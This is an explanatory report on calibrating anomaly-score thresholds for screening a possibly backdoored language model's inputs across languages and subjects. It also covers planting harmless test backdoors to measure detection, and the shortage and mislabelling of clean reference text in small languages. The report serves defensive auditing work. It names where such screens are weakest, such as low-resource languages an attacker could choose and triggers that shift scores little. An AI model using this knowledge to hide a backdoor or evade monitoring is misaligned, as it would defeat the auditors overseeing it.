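To be 95% sure that at most 1% of clean text will be flagged, an auditor can set the threshold at the highest score among 299 clean reference texts. More than 1% would be flagged only if all 299 scored below the top 1% of clean text, which has a probability of 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. This follows from an exact formula in Vovk's paper. The paper's simpler but cruder formula requires about 15,000 texts for similar assurance, so the choice of formula matters a great deal for a language with little available text.

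With many strata, some thresholds will almost certainly be too low by chance. If an auditor sets thresholds for 200 strata with 99 texts each, about 74 will have a true false-alarm rate above 1%, and about ten will have one above 3%. Those strata will keep producing extra alarms until their thresholds are changed, and the auditor could mistake the alarms for evidence of a trigger. The auditor can check by measuring the alarm rate on a fresh batch of clean text from the same stratum.

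Some auditors may prefer to limit the share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method, sorts the p-values of m inputs and finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest is at most q × i/m, where q is the tolerated share of false alarms. It then flags the inputs with the i smallest p-values. All the p-values in a stratum depend on the same reference set, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, but Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still works on average. The procedure needs a lot of reference text when triggers are rare. Suppose ten of 10,000 inputs contain a trigger and q is 10%. To flag just those ten, the procedure needs p-values of at most 0.1 × 10/10,000, or 0.01%, which requires at least 9,999 reference texts.

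### When strata multiply and overlap

Language, script and subject each multiply the number of strata. Penedo and colleagues treat each pair of language and script separately, so Arabic in Latin letters is separate from Arabic in its usual script. A hundred such pairs and eight subjects would make 800 strata. At α = 1%, these strata would need at least 79,200 texts in total, or 99 per stratum, and at 0.1% they would need nearly 800,000. The total may be easier to reach than the minimum in each stratum, since an auditor with a million texts might still have no Somali legal writing.

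Groups can also overlap, so that a Somali medical leaflet belongs to both "Somali" and "medicine". The auditor could compute a threshold for each group and apply the highest one among the groups a text belongs to. Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, point out that this kind of rule is systematically too cautious. In a screen, it would flag less than the intended share of clean text and miss triggers that a lower threshold would catch.

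Jung and colleagues instead build the threshold from a starting value and one correction per group. If the starting value is 15, Somali adds 6 and medicine adds 3, the leaflet's threshold is 24. Fifty languages and eight subjects then require 58 corrections instead of 400 separate thresholds. Their algorithm, BatchGCP, chooses all the corrections together by minimising a quantity called the pinball loss. For a text with score s and threshold t, the loss is

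(1 − α)(s − t) if s is above t, and α(t − s) otherwise.

At α = 1%, each point by which a score exceeds its threshold adds 0.99 to the loss, and each point by which it falls short adds 0.01. If the Somali correction rises slightly, the loss falls by 0.99 times the increase for each Somali text above its threshold and grows by 0.01 times the increase for each one below. These effects balance when exactly 1% of Somali texts lie above their thresholds. The same argument applies to every other group, so every group has the intended rate when the loss is at its minimum, even though groups share texts.

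The result covers each group the auditor listed, but not combinations of those groups. For example, if a tenth of Somali text is medical, the false-alarm rate could be 4% for medical text and 0.7% for the rest, yet average about 1% for Somali overall. The auditor can add "Somali medicine" as a group, but then needs enough Somali medical texts. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) describes a version with a correction for small samples. This version includes the new input in the fit, subtracts the fitted threshold from each score, and applies the ranking rule to the differences.

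BatchGCP is related to multicalibration, which originally concerned predicted probabilities. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) used it to predict whether a language model's answer was correct. Of the answers given a multicalibrated score of 80%, 80% should be correct within every listed group, such as mathematics questions or school-level questions, even when groups overlap. Jung and colleagues' second algorithm, BatchMVP, applies this stricter standard to thresholds. It repeatedly finds a combination of group and threshold value at which the error rate is off target and corrects the threshold there. On US census data, with groups defined by race and gender, both algorithms came closer to the target rate within groups than a pooled threshold or the most cautious group threshold did.

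Text does not come labeled by subject, so Detommaso and colleagues formed groups by clustering prompts by meaning and by asking the language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. An auditor could define domains the same way, though preferably with a model other than the suspect one. The researchers warn that multicalibration can overfit when a combination of group and score contains very few examples, so overlapping groups reduce the shortage of text but do not eliminate it.

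### A test on African languages

Vangala and Navya (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, compared a pooled threshold with separate thresholds for each language. They set thresholds on the confidence of text classifiers rather than on anomaly scores, but used the same formula for k. One classifier sorted news in 16 languages into seven topics. Another classified tweets as positive, negative or neutral. It was trained on 12 languages and also tested on two others, Oromo and Tigrinya.

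For each text, the system listed every label whose probability passed the threshold. If the list had exactly one label, the system applied it. Otherwise, it sent the text to a person. The target coverage, meaning how often the list contains the true label, was 90%. Missing the true label corresponds to a false alarm in a screen, because in both cases an ordinary example has scored beyond the threshold. A target coverage of 90% therefore corresponds to α = 10%.

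With a pooled threshold, coverage was 90.2% for news overall but only 77.5% for Somali, so 22.5% of Somali articles exceeded a threshold that 10% were meant to exceed. Setting a separate threshold for each language brought coverage close to 90% in every language.

| | Pooled threshold | Own thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage across all news | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| Coverage by language, news | 77.5% to 96.4% | 89.1% to 91.0% |
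| Somali labels applied automatically that were right | 79.5% | 94.4% |
| Somali news sent to a person | 9.5% | 42.9% |
| All news sent to a person | 6.6% | 10.1% |

Under the pooled threshold, coverage on news was 83.7% for Tigrinya, 86.8% for Swahili and 96.4% for Nigerian Pidgin. On tweets, seven of the 12 training languages fell more than two points short of the target with the pooled threshold, and none did with separate thresholds. The two languages missing from training fared worst. For Oromo, one of the two, the pooled system labelled 9.3% of tweets itself and got 33.8% of those right, about what guessing among three labels would achieve. With Oromo's own threshold, the system sent 96.8% of the tweets to a person.

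Vangala and Navya's classifier was unsure about Somali, so with a reliable threshold it could decide few Somali texts without human review. That extra review is a real drawback, but an anomaly screen that gives Somali its own threshold will usually send fewer clean Somali texts to a person. The screen's drawback, if any, would be missed triggers, which this experiment could not measure.

Vangala and Navya also varied the number of texts used to set each threshold. Average coverage was already 90.4% with 20 texts per language. The standard deviation between random draws fell from about 6 percentage points with 20 texts to 3 with 100 and 2 with 200. The beta distribution predicts 6.3, 3.0 and 2.1, so the theory fit real text in these languages well. They concluded that 100 to 200 texts per language are enough, but this applies to a 10% error rate. A screen with a 1% target would need 1,000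 to 2,000 clean texts per stratum for the same relative accuracy.

These results came from random splits of the data, which make the two halves exchangeable by design. When Vangala and Navya set thresholds on the tweet collection's official development set and tested them on its official test set, overall coverage fell to 87.9%. Even with their own thresholds, Moroccan Arabic dropped to 79.8%, and Algerian Arabic and Nigerian Pidgin both dropped to 84.8%. All three had reached 90% with random splits of the same data. The official news sets did not cause a similar drop. An auditor who sets a threshold on clean Moroccan Arabic from one collection and screens inputs from another could therefore get twice the intended number of false alarms, with no sign of the problem in the calibration data.

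### Filter thresholds in FineWeb2

The largest experiment on adapting thresholds to languages concerned the quality of training data. Developers of language models discard web pages that fail simple tests, such as having too many repeated lines or an unusual average word length. The usual limits were designed for English, and they suit other languages badly because, for example, Chinese words have fewer characters and German words have more. Penedo and colleagues compared five ways of setting the limits:

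- English keeps the English limit unchanged.
- MeanStd puts the limit as many standard deviations from the language's mean as the English limit is from the English mean.
- Quantile removes the same share of text as the English limit removes in English.
- 10Tail removes the most extreme 10% of the reference text.
- MedianRatio scales the English limit by the ratio of the two languages' medians.

They computed the limits from Wikipedia or ordinary web text and tested them in Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. For each combination of method, reference text and filter group, they trained one small model per language on the pages that passed the filters, for a total of 207 models with about 1.5 billion parameters each. They compared eight options for each of the two quality groups and seven for repetition. They ranked the options in each language by the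 models' scores on standard tests and averaged the ranks, with lower ranks being better.

| Filter group | No filter | English limits | Winner | Winner's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line endings and line length | 7.00 | not tested | 10Tail on Wikipedia | 3.00 |
| Word length and non-alphabetic words | 6.33 | not tested | Quantile on Wikipedia | 3.22 |
| Repeated lines and phrases | 6.22 | 4.22 | MeanStd on web text | 2.22 |

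Penedo and colleagues excluded any option that would have removed more than 75% of the text in some language, or none of it, which ruled out the English limits for two of the three groups. 10Tail and Quantile are similar to the Mondrian procedure, since both choose a share of text and find the value that cuts it off in the language's own reference text. MeanStd also uses the language's own statistics, but it cuts off the intended share only if scores have a similarly shaped distribution in both languages. MeanStd performed best on repetition, which shows that cutting off a fixed share does not always produce the best training data. A screen's threshold, however, is supposed to produce a fixed share of false alarms.

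The filters also removed far more pages than an auditor could accept as false alarms. Each of the winning 10Tail limits cut off a tenth of Wikipedia, but the filter group removed about 40% of web pages on average. Penedo and colleagues wanted to discard pages that looked less tidy than an encyclopaedia, but an auditor who set thresholds on Wikipedia and then screened web text would have to read those pages.

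Reference text in the wrong language can make a filter ineffective, as happened with Dagbani, a language with about a million native speakers. One of Penedo and colleagues' filters required each page to contain at least two of the language's most common words, from a list they took from Wikipedia. The Dagbani Wikipedia contained many untranslated English articles, so English words got onto the list. The language identification software had also labelled a large amount of English and German text as Dagbani, and the filter let most of it through, leaving two terabytes of supposed Dagbani. After the researchers cleaned the Wikipedia text and rebuilt the list, the filter removed more than 99% of that text.

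## Does an equal false-alarm rate give an equal chance of catching a trigger?

No, because a stratum's own threshold fixes only how often the screen flags clean text there. The detection rate also depends on how far a trigger raises the score and how widely the stratum's clean scores spread. The screen can have a 1% false-alarm rate in two languages and still catch most triggers in one but few in the other.

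### The invented example with a trigger

In the invented example, clean scores average 10 in English and 16 in language B, with standard deviations of 2 and 3. If a trigger adds 6 to the score of any text, triggered texts average 16 in English and 22 in B, with the same standard deviations.

With a pooled threshold of about 18.5, the screen catches about 10% of triggered texts in English, which makes up 95% of the text, and about 88% in B. Separate thresholds of 14.65 for English and 22.98 for B remove the excess false alarms in B and raise the catch rate in English to about 75%, but they lower it in B to about 37%.

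For bell curves like these, the calculation is

detection rate = Φ(Δ/σ − z)

Here Δ is the amount the trigger adds to a score, σ is the standard deviation of the stratum's scores, and z is how many standard deviations the threshold is above the clean mean, which is 2.33 for a 1% false-alarm rate. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. In English, Δ/σ is 3, so the chance of catching the trigger is Φ(3 − 2.33), or 75%. In B, Δ/σ is 2, so the chance is Φ(2 − 2.33), or 37%.

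Detection is weaker in B because its scores spread more widely, so the same 6 points stand out less. The high scores of B's clean texts are not the cause, since B's own threshold already corrects for them and the clean mean does not appear in the formula. If the trigger added 9 points in B, the two detection rates would be equal. AUROC shows little of the difference in detection rates at 6 points, since it would be 0.98 in English and 0.92 in B.

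Catching 75% of triggers in B would require a threshold near 20, which flags about 9% of clean B text. Among 5,000 clean B texts, false alarms would rise from 50 to about 460. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take more than 15 hours instead of less than two. Detecting more can also mean many more false alarms in real monitors. In Gao's test on high-stakes requests, raising the intended false-alarm rate from 5% to 10% increased detection only from 64% to 74%.

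### How far real triggers move the score

The same trigger can move the score by different amounts depending on how well the model has learned it. Keenan and colleagues tested a fixed trigger word at several points in training. On the small model Gemma 2 2B, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.779 after 1,024 training examples to 0.943 after 4,096. They counted only triggered inputs that produced the planted answer, so failed triggers do not explain the lower figure. If clean and triggered scores followed bell curves of equal width, these AUROCs would mean detecting about 11% and 46% of triggered inputs at a 1% false-alarm rate. A backdoor learned mainly from English examples might therefore raise the score less in B, although Keenan and colleagues did not compare languages.

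Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for backdoors, and research on hallucination detectors, a related kind, gives mixed results. These detectors look for answers that a model has made up, and some of them read its activations. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) reports that one such detector scored 98.4% in English and 96.2% in French on a standard test with the model Mistral 7B, but did worst in Amharic, which the model had rarely seen. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) found that detectors held up fairly well in languages such as Bengali and Urdu, even where the models' own answers got much worse. It suggests that this is because a model writing in such a language has to choose among many unfamiliar tokens, while a detector only has to decide between yes and no. An auditor therefore can't assume that a detector will do either badly or well in a language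 the model has rarely seen.

### What should the thresholds equalise?

The strongest practical argument for equal false-alarm rates is that an auditor can achieve them with clean text alone. No stratum escapes review, and none overwhelms its reviewers with false alarms. But research on conformal methods as decision aids shows that equal error rates can leave some groups worse served. These methods give a person a set of possible answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) explains that groups the model finds difficult need larger sets to reach the same rate, and larger sets are less useful. In its experiments, set size predicted how well people decided much better than the rate did, and it recommends equalizing set sizes instead. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) explains theoretically why an existing method that clusters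 similar cases regardless of group reduces the differences in set size. For a screen, the corresponding measure of usefulness is the detection rate.

Equal detection is appealing in security because an attacker who can choose the language may choose the one with the lowest detection rate. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) defines a similar aim for decisions about people, such as giving applicants who would repay a loan the same chance of getting one whatever group they belong to. A lender can achieve this by using records of who repaid to set a different threshold for each group, but the auditor has no examples of the real trigger. The threshold of 20 in B catches 75% of triggers only if the trigger adds 6 points. If it adds 3, the threshold catches 37% and still flags 9% of clean text.

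A fixed review budget is set by how many alarms people can read. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that review capacity sets the false-alarm rate in practice, and cites a design in which people could check only 2% of an AI agent's runs. When bad inputs are rare, nearly all alarms are false, so limiting alarms is almost the same as limiting false alarms. The auditor still has to divide the budget between strata, and the division that catches the most triggers depends on where triggers are likely to be.

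The table compares these choices in the invented example. False alarms are counted per 100,000 clean texts, 95,000 of them English. The last two rows show the thresholds that would catch the most triggered texts with 1,000 false alarms in total.

| Rule | Detection, English | Detection, B | False alarms, English | False alarms, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled threshold | 10% | 88% | 1 | 1,000 |
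| Equal false-alarm rates of 1% | 75% | 37% | 950 | 50 |
| Equal detection, English threshold unchanged | 75% | 75% | 950 | 460 |
| Equal detection, 1,000 false alarms in total | 70% | 70% | 645 | 355 |
| Most detections, triggers equally common in both languages | 75% | 40% | 940 | 60 |
| Most detections, half of all triggered texts in B | 65% | 79% | 425 | 575 |

If triggers are equally common in both languages, equal false-alarm rates are almost the best use of the budget. If the auditor thinks half of the triggered texts are in B, more than half of the alarms should be in B. The budget may also be harder to shift between languages than it appears in the table, since a reviewer who reads only English can't check B's alarms.

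*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) objects to equalising error rates at all. When the distribution of risk differs between groups, applying one risk threshold to everyone will usually produce different error rates, so it argues that the difference is poor evidence that the decisions are bad. This reasoning applies to scores that measure risk. An anomaly score does not, so the reasoning doesn't support a pooled threshold here. In the invented example, a score of 18.5 is about 3,800 times as common among triggered English texts as among clean ones, while in B the same score is more common among clean texts.

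Equal false-alarm rates are a sensible starting point because the auditor can set them without guessing about the trigger. If evidence suggests that detection is weak in a stratum, the auditor can lower that stratum's threshold as far as its reviewers can handle the extra alarms.

### A study of confidence thresholds in 51 languages

The best evidence that giving each language its own threshold can leave languages unequal comes from models' confidence in their answers, not from anomaly scores. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three models of the same kind as Jev, the model Brom studied. They sent each model the same 1,000 voice-assistant requests in 51 languages and asked which of 59 things the user wanted. The system acted automatically on answers with a probability of at least 0.9 and passed the other requests to a person.

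OpenAI's gpt-6-luna understood the request "hey siri what's the time" in all three languages, but its confidence was 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese, so only the English user got an automatic answer. It handled 59% of all English requests automatically, compared with 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. Among requests that a model answered correctly in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold more often, by an average of 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points depending on the model. English was ahead of every other language on all three models.

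Lower accuracy outside English explains only part of the gap in automatic handling. When Yao and colleagues adjusted the results as if 75% of answers were correct in every language, English requests were still handled automatically 6.9 to 9.0 percentage points more often. The gap also appeared in 622 requests written by native speakers of 16 African languages. Human translations of these requests into English passed the threshold 25.0 to 33.4 points more often than the originals, counting only requests that a model answered correctly in both versions.

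Yao and colleagues then gave each language its own threshold. They chose each threshold on a random half of the requests so that at most 5% of automatic decisions would be wrong, and tested it on the other half. Over 200 random splits, the error rate averaged 5.1% to 5.2%, close to the target, but English still had far more requests handled automatically.

| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
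|---|---|---|---|
| English requests handled automatically, own thresholds | 57.8% | 81.1% | 86.7% |
| Average for the other 50 languages, own thresholds | 40.5% | 63.1% | 67.8% |
| English lead, own thresholds | 17.3 points | 18.0 points | 18.9 points |
| English lead after translation, own thresholds | 13.7 points | 6.7 points | 10.8 points |
| English lead at 0.9, requests correct in both languages | 11.2 points | 11.7 points | 8.6 points |
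| The same lead after translation | 0.8 points | 1.0 points | 1.4 points |

The table shows that equal error rates did not close the gap. It does not show that separate thresholds for each language widened it, because the leads of 17.3 to 18.9 points cover all requests, while the leads at 0.9 cover only those answered correctly in both languages. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well in most other languages, and moving a threshold can't change that. An anomaly screen has the same limitation, although its thresholds control the share of clean text flagged rather than the share of automatic decisions that are wrong.

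A smaller experiment by Yao and colleagues tested thresholds closer to those an auditor would use. They applied Vangala and Navya's method to gpt-6-luna with 150 requests per language. Giving each language its own threshold brought every language to the 90% coverage target on average, but the gap in automatic handling between English and the lowest language grew from 30 points to 51. Part of the increase came from rounding gpt-6-luna's probabilities to two decimal places.

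Translating every request into English before the model saw it nearly closed the gap at 0.9. The requests had originally been translated from English, so translating them back could have recovered the original wording. This happened for 18.4% of them, but the improvement remained when Yao and colleagues left those out. When each language had its own threshold, translation reduced the English lead to between 6.7 and 13.7 points. The average for other languages rose clearly on two of the models, but the rise on gpt-6-luna was small enough to be due to chance.

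An auditor can't rely on translation as a remedy. If the trigger is a particular Somali phrase, translating the text removes that phrase, and the screen then scores a text that can't set off the backdoor.

### Measuring detection with planted triggers

An auditor who wants a detection rate for each stratum can create triggered texts by planting a harmless backdoor in a copy of the suspect model. Airports do something similar when they project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real luggage to see whether the staff notice. No published study seems to have used planted triggers to compare strata in an activation screen, but work on backdoors supplies most of the steps:

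1. Copy the suspect model, and keep the original for the real screen.
2. Choose a harmless behaviour, such as answering in capital letters, and several trigger phrases for each stratum. For a script without capitals, choose something else.
3. Train the copy on ordinary text from all the strata, with triggers in a small share of it.
4. Check in every stratum that the triggers work.
5. Recompute the anomaly score and all the thresholds on the copy, using clean text and the same target false-alarm rate.
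6. Add the triggers to new clean texts, and count how many exceed their stratum's threshold.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, show that planting a backdoor can be quick. They put eight harmless backdoors into models from three families. Each training example with a trigger began with the first 25 to 50 words of an English web page, followed by three unusual words and then the planted behaviour. Each backdoor appeared in 1% of the examples, and 50 training steps were usually enough. They checked each trigger on 1,000 new passages and found that some models had not learned some of the backdoors. Without this check in every language, an auditor could mistake a trigger that never worked in Somali for one that the screen missed.

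Strange words can raise the anomaly score even when they trigger nothing. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem when studying how Latin trigger phrases work inside a model. For each real trigger, they made ten fake ones, matching the number of tokens in each word. If a screen flags fake triggers as often as real ones, it is probably reacting to the odd wording and might miss a backdoor triggered by an ordinary phrase.

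The test also needs enough examples. With 100 triggered texts in a stratum and a measured detection rate of 37%, the margin of error is plus or minus nine to ten percentage points. More texts with the same phrase would reduce the margin, but they would still measure only how often that phrase is detected. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, a study of the airport tests, recommends pooling results and using a large library of fake threats that represent the real prohibited items. Airports know what those items are, but an auditor has no such list of hidden triggers, so the results apply only to triggers that resemble the planted ones.

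There is some evidence that different backdoors resemble each other inside a model. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes planting two new triggers in a Qwen 2.5 model that already had a backdoor. In the final layer, texts with the new triggers clustered close to texts with the old one, but the patterns in the middle layers were complex and hard to characterise. Lin and colleagues think the clusters formed because the new training had overwritten the old backdoor's response. The resemblance may therefore not exist in the original model, which is the one the auditor needs to screen.

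Bouger and colleagues found clearer differences between kinds of backdoor. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the trigger that switched its output to German, the triggers for French and for changes of letter case also lost their effect. Triggers that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", still worked almost every time after training removed any other kind. Removing a backdoor is different from detecting it, but these results suggest the kinds rely on partly different mechanisms, so an auditor should plant more than one kind.

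Planted backdoors may also be easier to detect than real ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models trained on narrow topics, such as false facts about baking. Comparing each model's activations before and after this training often revealed the topic, even on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of this trace, which is why step 3 uses so much of it. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) found that how well tools identified backdoored models also depended heavily on how intensely the backdoor had been trained. A low detection rate for planted triggers is therefore stronger evidence against a stratum's threshold than a high rate is in its favor.

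Some public models contain backdoors that their developers planted during the original training, which is closer to what an untrustworthy developer might do. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English and French models whose training data included 25,600 examples of a trigger that switches the output from English to French, and another 25,600 of one that switches it to German. Each trigger is three Latin words in an English text. An auditor could use these models to check a screen's English threshold, but there is no triggered text for them in Somali or any other small language.

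## How much clean reference text exists for small languages?

FineWeb2 has enough documents to set a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate in about two-thirds of the languages and scripts it covers. For most of those languages, however, the text is largely scripture or Wikipedia articles. Some of the text in FineWeb2 is also in the wrong language.

Reference text must be in the language and script of its stratum, resemble the text that the auditor will screen, contain no triggers, and come from a source that an attacker is unlikely to have altered. The evidence on existing collections comes from people who build training data and language identification software. They did not measure anomaly scores, so an auditor can only estimate what their findings mean for a threshold.

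### Counting documents

Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb2 from 96 snapshots of the web taken by the web archive Common Crawl between 2013 and April 2024. It covers 1,868 language-script pairs, excluding English. The table compares FineWeb2's document counts with the smallest sample sizes that give a finite threshold, treating each document as one sample.

| Target false-alarm rate | Fewest texts | Pairs with about that many documents or more | Share of all pairs |
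|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 1,226 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 474 | 25% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 203 | 11% |

The other 642 pairs have 100 documents or fewer, and many small languages have fewer than 20.

These counts overstate how much usable reference text a language has. An auditor who fits the anomaly score on half of a language's text has only the other half for setting the threshold, so a 1% target requires about 200 documents in total instead of 99. Documents from the same website also tend to share authors, subjects and page templates, so 100 pages from one site give the auditor less information than 100 pages from different sites. Penedo and colleagues removed near-copies within each language, so repeated pages do not inflate the counts much.

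Cutting long documents into passages produces more samples, but they are not independent. Suppose an auditor cuts 20 documents into 50 passages each, and the correlation between alarms on two passages from the same document is 0.2. The 1,000 passages then give about as much information about the false-alarm rate as

1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.2) ≈ 93

independent ones, which is too few for a 1% target.

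The counts also leave out short text. FineWeb2 drops pages with fewer than 50 words, but many chatbot prompts are shorter. Since length can change an anomaly score, a language with thousands of FineWeb2 documents may still have no suitable reference text for short prompts.

### Scripture, Wikipedia and little else

In 1,320 of the 1,868 pairs, or about 70%, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia, mostly the Bible. Penedo and colleagues looked through text in more than 500 languages and found that many had almost nothing else.

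The New Testament has 260 chapters. If a language's only online text were one translation of it, with a page for each chapter, the auditor would have 260 documents. That is enough to set a finite threshold at 1%, but fewer than the 299 needed for 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 1%. The documents would also all come from one ancient book and the same few translators. The suspect model was probably trained on them too, and may process them differently from text that wasn't in its training data.

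Nobody appears to have set an anomaly threshold on scripture and tested it on other text, where it could be too low or too high. In the invented example, clean texts in language B have an average score of 16 with a standard deviation of 3. Suppose these are chat messages, and scripture in B is more uniform, with an average of 13 and a standard deviation of 2. A threshold that flags 1% of scripture would be about 17.7, and it would flag 29% of clean chat messages. If archaic wording instead gave scripture an average of 19 and a standard deviation of 3, the threshold would be about 26. The screen would then catch only 9% of chat messages with a trigger that adds 6 points, compared with 37% using a threshold set on chat.

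Dividing the text by subject makes the shortage worse. If a language had 1,000 documents and half came from Bible and Wikipedia sites, 500 would remain for all other subjects. Spread evenly over seven subjects, such as law, medicine and news, that would be about 71 documents each, which is below the minimum for a 1% target. Three-quarters of the pairs in FineWeb2 have 1,000 documents or fewer, so most combinations of a small language and a specialist subject must have little or no reference text. Private chat is scarcer still, because web crawlers do not collect it.

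Some of the missing text may exist but not have been found. For many small languages, scripture is almost the only clean text for training language identification software. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, point out that GlotLID, the identifier behind FineWeb2, tends to pick out religious text when it sorts mixed web pages. A forum post in the same language may therefore get the wrong label or score below the confidence cut-off. FineWeb2 may exaggerate how much writing in these languages is religious, but an auditor who relies on GlotLID will miss the same text.

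### Why language labels fail for small languages

Most identifiers used on web-scale collections look at short strings of letters, which related languages often share. A small error rate on a large language can then swamp a small one. Penedo and colleagues give the share of correct labels as

precision = x·r / (x·r + (1 − x)·f)

Here x is the share of web pages written in the language, r is the share of those pages that the identifier correctly labels, and f is the share of other pages that it wrongly labels as being in the language.

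A language identifier can do very well on a balanced test and still produce a collection that is mostly in the wrong language. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues measured an average false-positive rate of 0.006% for GlotLID across 1,351 languages. Suppose an identifier with that rate is run on a million pages, ten of which are in a small language, and finds nine of the ten. It would also give that language's label to about 60 pages in other languages, so only nine of the 69 labels, or 13%, would be right. On a test with 1,000 pages in each of 200 languages, the same identifier would label 900 of the small language's pages correctly and give its label to about 12 other pages, for a precision of almost 99%.

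Languages also differ widely from the average. False labels are rare for a language unlike any other and common for one related to a language with much more text. Gilaki text, for example, has to be distinguished from nearly 59 million documents in Persian, a related language that uses the same script.

Standard tests also overstate accuracy because they use tidy text. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues had native speakers label lines from real web pages, then compared eight identifiers on these lines and on five older test sets. GlotLID's average F1 score was 96.5 out of 100 on FLORES+, a set of professional translations, and 68.6 on the web lines. The two sets cover different languages, which may explain part of the drop. No identifier scored above 75 on all six sets, even counting only the languages it was built to recognise. General-purpose language models did no better. On African languages,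 GPT-5 scored 66.6 and GlotLID 90.6, although newer models may have narrowed the gap.

*Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (Bapna, Caswell and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google collected web text in more than 1,500 languages. The team filtered the text, partly with a slower and more accurate language identifier, and discarded sentences whose apparent language differed from that of the rest of the page. They then audited 72 of the languages and found that between 70% and 100% of each language's text was in the right language, with a median of 80%.

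For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues estimated contamination by looking for characteristic words. They counted a word as characteristic of a language if more than 85% of its occurrences across all the languages were in that language. A document with none of its supposed language's characteristic words was probably mislabelled. In about a third of some 1,900 languages, more than 10% of documents had none.

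Penedo and colleagues removed the failing documents from those languages, except where the web address suggested that the label was right. The table shows how much this improved the three collections that native speakers checked, and how the remaining errors could affect a threshold with a 1% target. For that calculation, real text in the small language scores like language B in the invented example, and mislabelled text scores like English, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2.

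| | Right language, before filtering | False alarms on real text (invented scores) | Right language, after filtering | False alarms on real text (invented scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 69% | 1.4% | 95% | 1.1% |
| Gilaki | 2.1% | 45% | 27% | 3.7% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.75% | 50% | 4.1% | 24% |

Mislabeled text from a larger related language lowers the threshold because that text is more familiar to the model. When 5% of the labels are wrong, as in Bavarian, the false-alarm rate barely changes. But when most of the reference text is in the larger language, the threshold mainly reflects that language, and ordinary writing in the small language starts to trigger false alarms.

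Garbled pages with unusually high scores would instead raise the threshold, just as triggered texts in the reference set can. GlotLID has special labels for some of this material, such as badly converted PDFs and text in the wrong encoding, and these labels should keep much of it out.

A large document count doesn't show that the documents are labeled correctly. FineWeb2 lists about 2.4 million documents in Moroccan Arabic, but if the audit's 4.1% holds for all of them, only about 98,000 are actually in that language. That would still be plenty for a threshold if the auditor could pick them out. FineWeb2 also lists 506 million words of Middle High German, which people stopped writing around 1500. That is nearly as many as the 570 million it lists for Swahili, which has tens of millions of speakers, so much of the text labeled Middle High German is probably mislabeled.

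Language identifiers continue to improve. *OpenLID-v3*, an experience report from February 2026, deals with their most important weakness for this purpose, low precision on closely related languages (*OpenLID-v3*, 2026).

### Machine-translated articles

Wikipedia is the obvious alternative to scripture, with editions in over 340 languages, but a growing share of the text in its smaller editions is machine-translated. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) reports that when Kenneth Wehr took over the Greenlandic edition, he began by deleting almost everything in it. Volunteers working on four African languages told the magazine that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine's own check of the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, suggested that more than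 two-thirds of the longer pages contained machine-translated passages.

Volunteers' estimates are rough, but a systematic count also found heavy use of automation in Swahili Wikipedia. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) examined 106 Swahili articles and flagged 44 (41.5%) because bots or Wikipedia's translation tool had played a large part in making them. The share was 15% for Hindi and 7% or less for most European languages. Editors may have thoroughly corrected some of the translated articles, so the count does not show how much of the Swahili reads unnaturally.

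Wikipedia text also has older problems. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) filtered every non-English edition the way developers normally filter web pages. This removed a large share of the text, including passages in the wrong language or script, near-empty template articles and much bot-written material. Penedo and colleagues suspect that language identifiers trained on Wikipedia learn to label English as the small language when an edition contains untranslated English articles, as the Dagbani edition does. An auditor who checks Wikipedia text with such an identifier could then miss the English articles.

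A threshold set on machine-translated Somali may be wrong for text written by Somali speakers. If the translations stay close to English in phrasing and subject, they may get lower anomaly scores than that text, which would make the threshold too low. If they contain odd errors, the threshold may be too high. The same uncertainty applies to Feng and colleagues' result for machine-translated Swahili.

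### Collections that people have checked

Smaller collections have more reliable language labels. FLORES+ covers more than 200 languages, and the language of its text is rarely in doubt because professional translators produced it. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues note, however, that it consists of non-fiction without the clutter of real web pages. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights exists in even more languages, but it provides only about 90 lines in each, just short of the 99 needed for a 1% target, and all of them are legal prose.

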